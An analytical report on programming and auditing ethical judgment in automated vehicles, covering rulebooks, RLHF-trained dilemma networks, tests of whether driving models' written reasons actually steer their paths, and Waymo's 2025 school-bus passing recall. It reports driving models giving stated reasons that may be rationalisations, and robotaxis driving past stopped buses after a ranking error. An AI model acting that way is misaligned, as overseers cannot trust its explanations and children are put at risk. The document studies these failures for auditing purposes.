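Engineers who don't rank every rule still have to decide which ones the car may never trade away. Thornton, Pan and colleagues at Stanford (2017) treated this as a choice between constraints, which forbid certain trajectories, and costs, which can be traded off against each other, in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) had set out the reasoning in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*.

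They argue that avoiding collisions should be a constraint. Making a collision a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel hides how different the two are, and such extreme weights can also make the calculation unstable. They think traffic laws work better as costs, since drivers already treat them that way when they slightly exceed the speed limit or cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle.

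Their simulation of a blocked lane supports this. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, adding to the blockage for traffic behind. With softer boundaries, it went around through the other lane or along the shoulder, depending on which carried the lower penalty. The constraint against collisions still prevented it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic.

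When no trajectory satisfies all the constraints, the software uses slack variables to replace them with very large penalties, whose sizes set the order of priority. Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. These rules need only a rough classification of what is in the road and no estimate of injuries.

The simplicity has a drawback, which they partly acknowledge. Read strictly, their order would have the car hit another vehicle head-on rather than bump a cyclist at walking pace. With slack variables, a developer could avoid that result by making the penalty depend on the speed of impact. But the supposedly hard limit would then become a weighted penalty in the situations where people most want a firm rule.

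Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, rank three duties: maintain the duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm and follow the traffic code. They warn against treating the code as one consideration to balance against others. If driverless cars obey the code strictly, legislators can change how the cars behave by changing it, which works less well with human drivers.

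This ranking lets a car cross a line to avoid hitting someone. American courts accept a similar defence of necessity, for example when a driver breaks a rule to prevent injury. A parked van in the way threatens nobody, so the defence would probably not justify crossing a solid line to save time. Under the stricter view the car probably has to wait, as it would in Germany unless its human supervisor approved the manoeuvre. The two positions differ less about safety than about whether a company may choose to break a traffic law for convenience.

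### Open terms and unlisted exceptions

Many traffic rules set requirements without giving a number. The American model code requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, take "due care" towards pedestrians and cyclists, and change lanes only when they can do so "with safety". *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2020) reports that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the basis of many countries' traffic law, does not define how large a safe distance is either. The paper supplies a definition and proves that its software checks it correctly, but does not show that a court would adopt the same definition.

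Courts sometimes provide the number that a vague traffic rule lacks. A German rule requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes, and for trucks, courts had settled on 10 km/h. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. They also found no legal threshold for "dense traffic" and settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

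A developer can also leave a term partly open. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a method that expresses the German distance rule as two formulas, because the rule applies only "generally". One formula is true only when a car certainly complies, and the other only when it certainly violates the rule. A person judges the cases in between. This makes the uncertainty explicit, which is useful for an audit, but a planner still has to act in those cases. It could stay on the side of certain compliance, though the car may then drive more cautiously than the law requires.

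Exceptions are harder, even when the law lists them. Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, then add every exception to the premise in negated form. The German ban on overtaking on the right has exceptions for three special types of lane, for dense traffic and for multi-lane roads in towns.

Traffic laws can also conflict. Traffic on a motorway has the right of way, but drivers must let others merge in turn where a lane ends, and the legislature has not specified which rule prevails. A developer who ranks one above the other gives the car a clear instruction but also settles that legal question.

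A rulebook can't list every exception in advance. For example, driving through a red light to take an injured person to hospital can be lawful, but that exception comes from court decisions, not the traffic code. Developers can add new exceptions as they discover them, but Censi and colleagues show that only a rule added at the lowest rank is sure to preserve every existing preference between outcomes. Important exceptions usually belong at a higher rank, where adding one can reverse choices that the car made correctly before, so testers have to check those choices again.

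### Priorities that depend on the situation

Some researchers would let the order change with the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may rank progress above rules about the road and drive against traffic.

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) presents a proposal by Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and colleagues, under which the operational design domain would also specify the priorities among values that apply under its conditions. Punctuality could outrank saving energy on the way to an important meeting, and the order could be reversed on a leisure trip. Where neither value clearly comes first, the car could ask the passenger or a fleet manager.

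For the van, the priorities could allow crossing the line on a straight road with a clear view but not before a bend. A regulator could read and test such a rule. Asking the passenger is reasonable for a choice between punctuality and energy, but a passenger in a hurry is a poor judge of how much risk an oncoming driver should bear. There may also be no time to ask. In the proposal's opening example, a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to respond. The list of conditions, like a list of exceptions, can be incomplete. Rakow and colleagues accept this and suggest designers collect examples of conflicts and revise the domain as cars encounter new ones.

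Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, replace the fixed order with a score for how well each trajectory serves the reasons of the people affected. They tested this in a simulation of the slow cyclist and the double solid line, with no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and not to be followed for long. Each gives every trajectory a score between 0 and 1, and the framework combines the scores using weights.

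With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. This result doesn't show that close passes are ethical, because it depends heavily on the shape of the scoring functions. A car one metre over the line still gets about 0.82 from the policymaker, and one that passes a metre closer than the cyclist's threshold still gets about 0.82 from the cyclist. But following the cyclist for ten seconds longer than the driver's patience allows cuts the driver's score to about 0.14. If the policymaker gave 0 for any crossing, as a police officer might, overtaking would look much worse. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people would see compliance as all or nothing.

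Small changes in the weights also switched the preferred trajectory abruptly. To prevent developers from ignoring anyone, the framework multiplies the total by a "balance" factor, which falls as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if one person's weight is zero. For any given weights, however, the factor is the same for every trajectory, so it can lower all the scores but can't change which trajectory ranks first. It therefore does little to protect a cyclist whose weight is small but not zero.

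The framework is meant to evaluate a planner's choices, not to replace the planner. A regulator could use it without seeing the source code, by working backwards from a car's choice to the weights that would explain it. Many weights would fit a single choice, so the regulator would need to observe the car in a range of situations to narrow them down.

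## Learning the judgment from human choices

Anyone who writes a cost function or a rulebook has to think of the relevant facts beforehand and can easily miss one, as the example of the pedestrian running from an attacker shows. Some engineers therefore train a neural network on people's choices, either between outcomes or behind the wheel, instead of writing the judgment down. Mbrice and colleagues support this approach, arguing that a rule such as "minimize casualties" is easy to code but leaves out the duties and circumstances that people weigh when they judge a case. A network trained on enough judgments might reflect these without anyone listing them.

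The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of language models also use. People compare pairs of outcomes, a reward model learns to score outcomes as those people would, and a second network learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. DRIVE's *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) outlines a version that would learn from judgments like those in the Moral Machine and let the trained system steer or brake the car.

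### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues built the Ethical Decision Head at Stony Brook University, where a team of students and faculty works on moral programming for dilemma cases, according to the university's *Automotive Ethics Laboratory*. The system takes over from the ordinary driving software only when braking can't prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers blocked the network's outputs for braking and accelerating, so the system can't brake hard in its lane to soften the impact, which is the default that Hölzer recommends.

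Training replaces the formula, but someone still has to decide which facts the network receives. It receives each scene as 40 numbers, including the car's speed and lane position, the number of passengers, the obstacle's relative speed, and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. Nothing else can affect its choice, so if none of the numbers records that a pedestrian is fleeing, human feedback cannot teach the network to take that into account.

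The reward model takes the 40 numbers and an action, and returns a score, R. To train it, raters look at two options, A and B, and choose the more ethically appropriate one. The model assumes that the probability of their choosing A depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 95% if A scores 3 points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' answers as well as possible.

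This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the scores can be used to compare actions but not to judge whether any of them is acceptable. The formula also hides disagreement between raters. If one rater always picks A and another always picks B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, which matches neither rater's view.

The network that chooses the action learns to maximise a weighted sum:

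R_total = 0.3 · R_base + 0.7 · R_learned

R_base covers basic safety constraints, and R_learned is the reward model's score, rescaled to lie between −3 and 3. The researchers gave R_learned a weight of 0.7 so that human preferences would dominate. This weight is like those in the Munich planner, and no rater helped set it. It also affects whether the safety constraints can be overridden. The weighted learned term can differ by up to 4.2 between two actions, so a constraint is guaranteed to override it only if the constraint's penalty in R_base is greater than 14.

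### Two raters and 200 scenarios

The team wrote 200 emergency scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each had a "utilitarian" answer, defined in a codebook as the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two people from a college population, neither formally trained in these ethical theories, compared pairs of options for the reward model.

The network trained with their feedback gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). This is a poor result, because a program that always swerved left would have been right in 100 of the 200 scenarios. The trained network did not swerve left in any of them.

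When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the network directly on the reward from its environment, accuracy during training peaked at 90.3%. This figure isn't comparable with the 42.5%, because it comes from training and Mbrice and colleagues don't say which scenarios it covers. No whole number of correct answers out of the 40 test scenarios, the 160 training scenarios or all 200 gives 90.3%, so it may be an average over many decisions made during training. A fairer comparison is between the two training curves, where the version with human feedback levelled off near 50%. The gap is still wide, but it doesn't show how well the version without feedback would handle new scenarios.

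Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the method learns ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it. They report that the two raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards someone else, and that the network accurately learned this preference. Two people are far too few to support a claim about humans in general, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The conclusion is doubtful even for those two people. The reported accuracy measures the network's agreement with the codebook, not with the raters. A network that had learned the raters' views perfectly and one that had learned nothing useful could both score 42.5%. Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation for the errors, because the codebook counts only pedestrians, so a swerve that endangered the passengers to spare more pedestrians would be scored as correct. A preference for inaction could explain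 why the network often stayed on course, but not why it swerved right and never left.

The paper contains another explanation. In one of its graphs, the learned score levels off while the true result keeps getting worse, and the caption attributes this to overfitting to "human preference noise", which is not a moral view. Because of overfitting, the researchers had already made the reward model update less often. The "Kantian" condition can't show which explanation is right, because its one constant answer tests only whether the training software works.

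A better test would use many more raters, report how often they agreed, and hold back some of their comparisons to see whether the reward model predicts them. The same method could cover everyday driving, with people comparing two ways of passing a cyclist instead of two crashes. The choice of raters would matter a great deal, since passengers might accept a closer pass than cyclists would.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

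Recordings of ordinary driving contain far more human choices than any panel of raters could supply, but a network trained on them is hard to inspect. Some companies have therefore trained driving models to state their reasons in words. Wayve launched one, LINGO-1, in 2023, trained on commentary that expert drivers gave while driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, also controls the car, and can explain that it is slowing down for pedestrians, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. NVIDIA claims more for Alpamayo 1.5 in *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), saying that its explanations establish "causal reasoning that improves safety auditing".

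Whether that is true depends partly on how a model produces its text and its path. Waymo's research model EMMA writes everything as plain text, including the planned path (*EMMA*, 2024). Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) lists verifying intermediate decision-making steps among the remaining challenges.

Waymo says its later system runs a language model trained with Google's Gemini alongside a faster network for sensor data, and that both feed a decoder that generates the path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the language model can signal that the car should turn around even though the lane is clear. Understanding AI cites slow responses and weak geometric reasoning as drawbacks of relying on a model like EMMA alone. Tsui's (2026) diagram of the later system, in *ML at Waymo*, includes "rationales" but does not show whether cars write them while driving.

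More is publicly known about Alpamayo. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason for what the car should do. A separate decoder then refines random numbers, in ten steps, into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The decoder has access to the model's internal record of the images and motion as well as the text, so it can plan around a cyclist in the images regardless of the text.

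The current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, divides the work in the same way but uses a larger model. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* gives 4 August 2026 as the release date of the model's weights. NVIDIA says the decoder turns the larger model's "internal representation" into a path, so it is unclear from this description how much the written sentence contributes to the path.

The reasons in Alpamayo's training data are reconstructed from recorded drives. A person, or a language model such as GPT-5, reviews two seconds of a drive and lists what might matter, then reviews the next six seconds to see what the car did and writes a sentence connecting the two. This procedure is meant to keep later events out of the reason, but it can't recover what the driver was thinking. The labelling tool in Alpamayo 2 Super also receives the car's later path by default. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable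 Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) proposes making a model commit to a decision before it receives any possible future paths, so that the outcome can't influence its reasoning. LINGO-1's training data avoids part of this problem because the drivers spoke as they drove, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.

Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo's written reasons and paths agree. Software translated each path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left. The model received a reward of 1 if its written reasons described the same behaviour and 0 if they did not. Agreement improved by 37%. However, a model can get this reward either by driving as it has written or by describing what it was going to do anyway.

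### Whether the reason steers the car

A tester can distinguish these possibilities by changing only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), using two Alpamayo models and two other research models, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's written reason, and had the model plan again. Some edits deleted the reason. Others rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or negated it by saying there was no need to stop.

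Any change in wording can move the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved. The table gives the average movement in metres, with the paraphrase effect subtracted for the three text edits. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
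|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

The text does affect the path Alpamayo-1.5 plans. Rewriting the decision moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. But deleting the reason moved it hardly any further than a paraphrase did, so the model can evidently plan nearly the same path without a written reason. The presence of normal text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than what the text said.

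Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between the decision and the path in Alpamayo-1.5. Manalu and colleagues report that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not undergone reinforcement learning, and that the two models otherwise share a design. Negating the decision moved the path six times as far in Alpamayo-1.5 as in Alpamayo-R1. If reinforcement learning caused this difference, it did more than teach the model to describe its path accurately.

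A small effect has a safety benefit. These edits pair false text with correct images, and a car that followed text describing a clear road while its cameras showed a pedestrian would be dangerous. But a small effect also makes the stated reasons less informative about why the car acts.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tried this on only one scene. The average from Manalu and colleagues is better evidence because it covers 349 recorded events. Chembu and colleagues also tested 13 models on questions about what causes what in a traffic scene. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the models' paths (r = −0.1). The estimate is imprecise with only 13 models, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that explains traffic well also drives well.

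Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to planning, but leaving out the car's speed, past motion and route made a large one. One model with neither images nor written reasoning planned as well as or better than the full version. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training, not a cause of the plan.

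They trained these models themselves, so the result may not carry over to Alpamayo. Nvidia reports that training on written reasons improved Alpamayo-R1's planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult cases. But reasons can help a model learn to drive without being the basis of its decisions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. They had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasons before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved where the reasons had not, and sometimes where the reasons had got worse.

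Agreement between a model's stated reason and its path does not show that the reason determined the path. Manalu and colleagues checked whether each model's path ended on the side given in its text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases, although rewriting its written decision moved its path very little. The text and the path may have a common cause. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left.

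Alpamayo-1.5 did much worse on this check, with only 71 matches in 155 cases, about what chance would give. But the check uses only the end of the path, which is unfair to the model. In a nudge, the car moves aside and then returns to its line, so it can do exactly what its text describes and still finish a few centimetres to the other side. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the text and the path were unrelated.

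Another experiment edited the camera images instead of the text, erasing the object that the text named. The models then generated new reasons that no longer mentioned the object, but their planned paths did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. After the edit, it gave another vehicle as its reason for nudging left, but planned roughly the same path as before.

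Training may improve this. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its description of the scene, its reasons and its path consistent with each other. By their measure, its responses to edited versions of rare scenes were 1.6 times as good as those of a leading model.

### What an auditor can infer

If a car passes close to a cyclist and its model has written "Nudge left to clear the cyclist", an auditor can treat this as evidence that the model detected a cyclist, because when researchers erased objects, the model's written reasons stopped mentioning them. The evidence is not conclusive, since *Alpamayo-R1* warns that models trained only by imitation can cite things that are not there.

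If the car is yielding according to the text but the path accelerates, the text can't be a faithful account of the decision, and the auditor has found something to investigate. Foutter and colleagues explain that a reason that produced an action must be consistent with it, but a consistent reason may still be a rationalisation of a decision that the model reached in another way.

The sentence therefore does not establish that the cyclist caused the nudge, and an auditor cannot assume that anything it leaves out had no effect. The labels that Alpamayo learned from contain at most one decision about speed and one about steering, along with the factors that the labeller thought decisive. An oncoming car may have influenced the path even if the sentence doesn't mention it.

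A good score for reasoning doesn't fill this gap, because a model can evidently write good reasons for a drive without planning it. On a benchmark that compares a model's reasons with reference answers, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.502, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433.

NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, like its predecessors, as a teacher model, so a different model may be driving the car. If the large model is used to explain a recorded drive afterwards, its text is an outside interpretation of the scene. The decision log should record which software version generated the explanation and when, because the auditor needs to know both.

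To test whether the stated reason influenced the path, the auditor can rerun the recording on the same software version, first without the cyclist and then with the text altered. Each run needs several repeats because the decoder starts from random numbers, and the text edits need a paraphrase for comparison. If the path changes when the cyclist is removed but not when the text is altered, the cyclist influenced the path but the stated reason did not.

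Even a reason that passes these tests leaves out much of the ethical judgment. "Nudge left to clear the cyclist" is equally true of a car that leaves 0.8 metres and one that leaves 1.5. The labels in Alpamayo's training data distinguish a nudge within the lane from one that crosses the line, but they need not include a distance, an estimate of the risk to an oncoming driver or a list of the paths that the model rejected. To find out how the car distributes risk among road users, an auditor has to measure where it drives.

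## Testing the judgment before and after release

Measuring where a car drives is easy at one street corner and hard across a whole fleet, so developers and regulators combine several kinds of test. A rule that leaves little room for interpretation makes it easier to compare them. When children get on or off an American school bus, the bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Cars must stop and stay stopped until the signals are off. (There are exceptions, mainly for traffic on the far side of a divided road.)

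### Proof, simulation and the test track

A mathematical proof gives the firmest result and covers the least. In the kind of logic that Maierhofer and colleagues used for following distances, the bus rule might read:

G( must_stop_here ∧ signals_active ⇒ ¬passes_bus )

If an engineer proves that a planner always obeys this formula, the proof covers every situation the model can represent, which no number of trials could do. But the proof assumes that "signals_active" is correct. If the perception software classifies flashing lights as off, the planner can send the car past the bus and still satisfy the formula.

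A failed proof can be useful too. Suppose the planner also has a rule to get out of the way of buses. The proof would then fail, ideally producing a counterexample in which the bus is signalling and the planner calculates that the car is blocking it. Waymo's cars had a conflict much like this in autumn 2025, which the company found by analysing events on the road.

Proving anything about a large neural network is hard. A developer can instead prove that a small checking layer rejects any trajectory past a signalling bus, though that layer may depend on the same perception software.

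Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track. A tester can put a bus in any lane, hide one of its lights behind a tree, add rain and run thousands of versions overnight. The simplest method replays a recorded drive in which only the car's software can make new choices. This can show whether the car stops, but it is a less reliable test of whether the car stays stopped, because the other road users don't react to the waiting car. They didn't react in the Munich planner's simulations either. Simulating road users who react solves this problem, but the results then depend on a model of how people behave.

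Simulated images can also be unrealistic. A real camera may capture a flashing light in its dark phase several times in a row, but a simulated camera will do so only if someone has modelled the effect. On a test track, the bus, the lights and the sensors are all real, so testers can check the simulation by running the same scene in both settings. Because each track test takes minutes to set up and repeat, track testing can find gross failures but will usually miss rare ones.

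### How many clean encounters are enough

Public roads supply the cases that nobody thought to test, and a simple calculation shows how many are needed. Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing each time it meets a signalling bus, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 / n

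(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) After n encounters with no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes some 30,000 clean encounters. Any failure along the way raises the number:

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Encounters needed to show a rate under 1 in 10,000 |
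|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and representative, that the software stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. Thirty thousand encounters at the same few stops, with one model of bus in clear weather, are not independent evidence about buses in general. Strictly, every new release resets the count to zero, although a developer can argue that a particular change could not have affected how the car behaves around buses.

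Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than the American average at the time. Waymo's 200 million miles are on a similar scale, but they span many versions of the software.

Crash statistics also leave out most rule violations. A car that passes a signalling bus usually hits nobody, so the violation does not appear in the injury figures that Peña gave the Senate. A fleet could break this rule every week and still have an excellent injury record.

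### The written safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It sets out what a developer's safety case should contain. In the safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test.

The claim that a car stays stopped for school buses might depend on the smaller claims that its perception system recognises the signals on every type of bus, that no other driving rule takes precedence, that any human who advises the car answers correctly, and that all three remain true when the software changes. Track tests and road data could support the first claim, and a proof could support the second. An independent assessor then looks for missing claims and weak evidence. The standard also expects developers to choose measurements that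 would show, after release, that a claim has become false, such as the number of stopped school buses the cars have passed.

Such a document can reveal gaps before anyone is hurt, but it cannot replace evidence the developer never collected, and outsiders can assess only the parts of the argument that the developer discloses.

### Changing only the pedestrian

The rule that a car must ignore personal characteristics needs a different kind of test, because average results can look good even when the car performs badly for one group. In a paired test, the tester runs the same scene twice and changes only one feature of a pedestrian, such as age, skin colour or wheelchair use. The tester then compares when the car detected the person and what trajectory it chose.

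The car should detect the pedestrian equally early in both runs. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay uses up about seven metres in which the car could have braked. Skin colour should make no difference to the car's trajectory, but the car may have good reason to give a wheelchair user more time to cross, and German law requires extra care near children. The tester therefore needs the developer's stated rule beforehand to judge whether a difference in trajectory is justified.

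The pairs in which the two runs give different results show whether the software detects one group more often than another. In an invented example, a tester makes 1,000 pairs with an adult in one version and a child in the other. The software detects both people in 940 pairs, neither in 20, only the adult in 30 and only the child in 10. If age made no difference, the 40 mismatched pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests.

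Children are usually shorter than adults, so a tester who wants to separate the effect of age from that of height needs pairs that include a short adult. Editing a photograph may also leave traces that affect detection. Testers can measure this effect with a control edit, such as changing the colour of a coat.

The best-known evidence on unequal detection comes from street photographs, not matched pairs. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that standard detection software was more accurate for pedestrians with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the gap.

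Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in a study first released in 2023. The first version reported accuracy 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for lighter than for darker skin. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasizes age and reports that the proportion of pedestrians missed was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. It also reports significant differences between men and women at night. The finding on age is based on more data, with 20,115 labels for age and only 3,513 for skin tone.

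The researchers tested camera software on single images, so these figures do not measure the performance of any robotaxi. A robotaxi gets many images a second and may also have lidar and radar, which do not depend on visible colour. Neither study covered wheelchair users. But the gap for children is large enough that a developer who claims equal treatment should publish paired results for the complete system.

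### The passes in Austin and Atlanta

The school-bus rule is much clearer than anything about fairness between pedestrians, yet Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly. The best records come from Austin, Texas, because cameras on all 519 of the school district's buses film drivers who pass illegally (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The cameras filmed 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

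The federal investigation began with a case in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, that would be a failure of perception, although the children getting off might have been reason enough to wait.

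On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and gave a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The features had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

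In rulebook terms, this is a ranking error triggered by a prediction. Each rule is sensible by itself, but "don't hold up the bus" took precedence over "stay stopped for the bus". Waymo decided on 30 October to reverse the priority and installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first case it knew of.

The case also shows why miles driven before a software change may be weak evidence of how the car will behave afterwards. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that exposed the conflict. The safety researcher Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around buses.

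The defect behind the recall doesn't explain all 19 filmed passes. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September, so even if all 12 came from Austin, it can't explain at least seven of the passes. In some videos, a car drove past the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That looks more like late detection than a decision to move off again, though video from outside the car isn't enough to confirm this. Waymo said it also collected data with the school district on the buses' light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which suggests that its engineers were considering perception too.

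All 19 filmed passes took place by 14 November, three days before the last cars received the fix, so they do not show that cars with the new software were still failing. Many reports nevertheless treat five of them as proof that the repair failed. In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district complained that these five came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. The five passes contradict that assurance, and one car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

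The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it judged its fixes sufficient to improve safety. In 2026, however, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix for software that could let its cars drive into closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

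In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, there were 240 encounters. Even with no failures, that would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 80. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the test.

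### The question and the wrong answer

The district confirmed to The Independent that its count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The last case, on 12 January, is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of it, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

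At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three others drove past the bus. The car then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service through which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a car that is driving itself. A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

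The car had behaved better than the traffic around it until the human agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. A planner proved to obey the bus rule could have done the same as this car, because the formula requires nothing when its input is "no active signals". For the same reason, the November repair, which made cars stay put for a bus with its signals on, might have worked exactly as designed.

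Human advice therefore needs testing like any other component. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars ask agents about one bus in 100 and the agents answer one question in 100 wrongly. If the car always follows the answer, and every wrong answer is a "No" when the bus is signalling, the agents cause one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, even with perfect sensors and rules. Waymo could measure the agents' error rate by showing them recorded scenes whose answers are known, with the same images and time pressure as on the road.

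### Better or worse than human drivers

Peña said in January that the cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that he was confident they outperformed human drivers (Education Week, 2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the school-bus rules.

The disagreement depends on what share of the Austin traffic that met signalling buses was Waymo's. NewsNation reports more than 6,700 school-bus citations in the district since August 2025, and Waymo's 19 passes are about 0.3% of that. Waymo's cars did better than average if they made up more than 0.3% of that traffic, and worse if they made up less. For Koopman's figure to hold on these counts, their share would have to be around 0.03%. Peña's "thousands" doesn't help determine the share, because it covers the whole country and may include buses that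 were not signalling.

The record rules out a very low failure rate that autumn. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo's cars had failed only once in every 10,000 encounters with a signalling bus, they would have had to meet 15,000 such buses a week in Austin to produce that count.

### After the repair

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that this is nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), so opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

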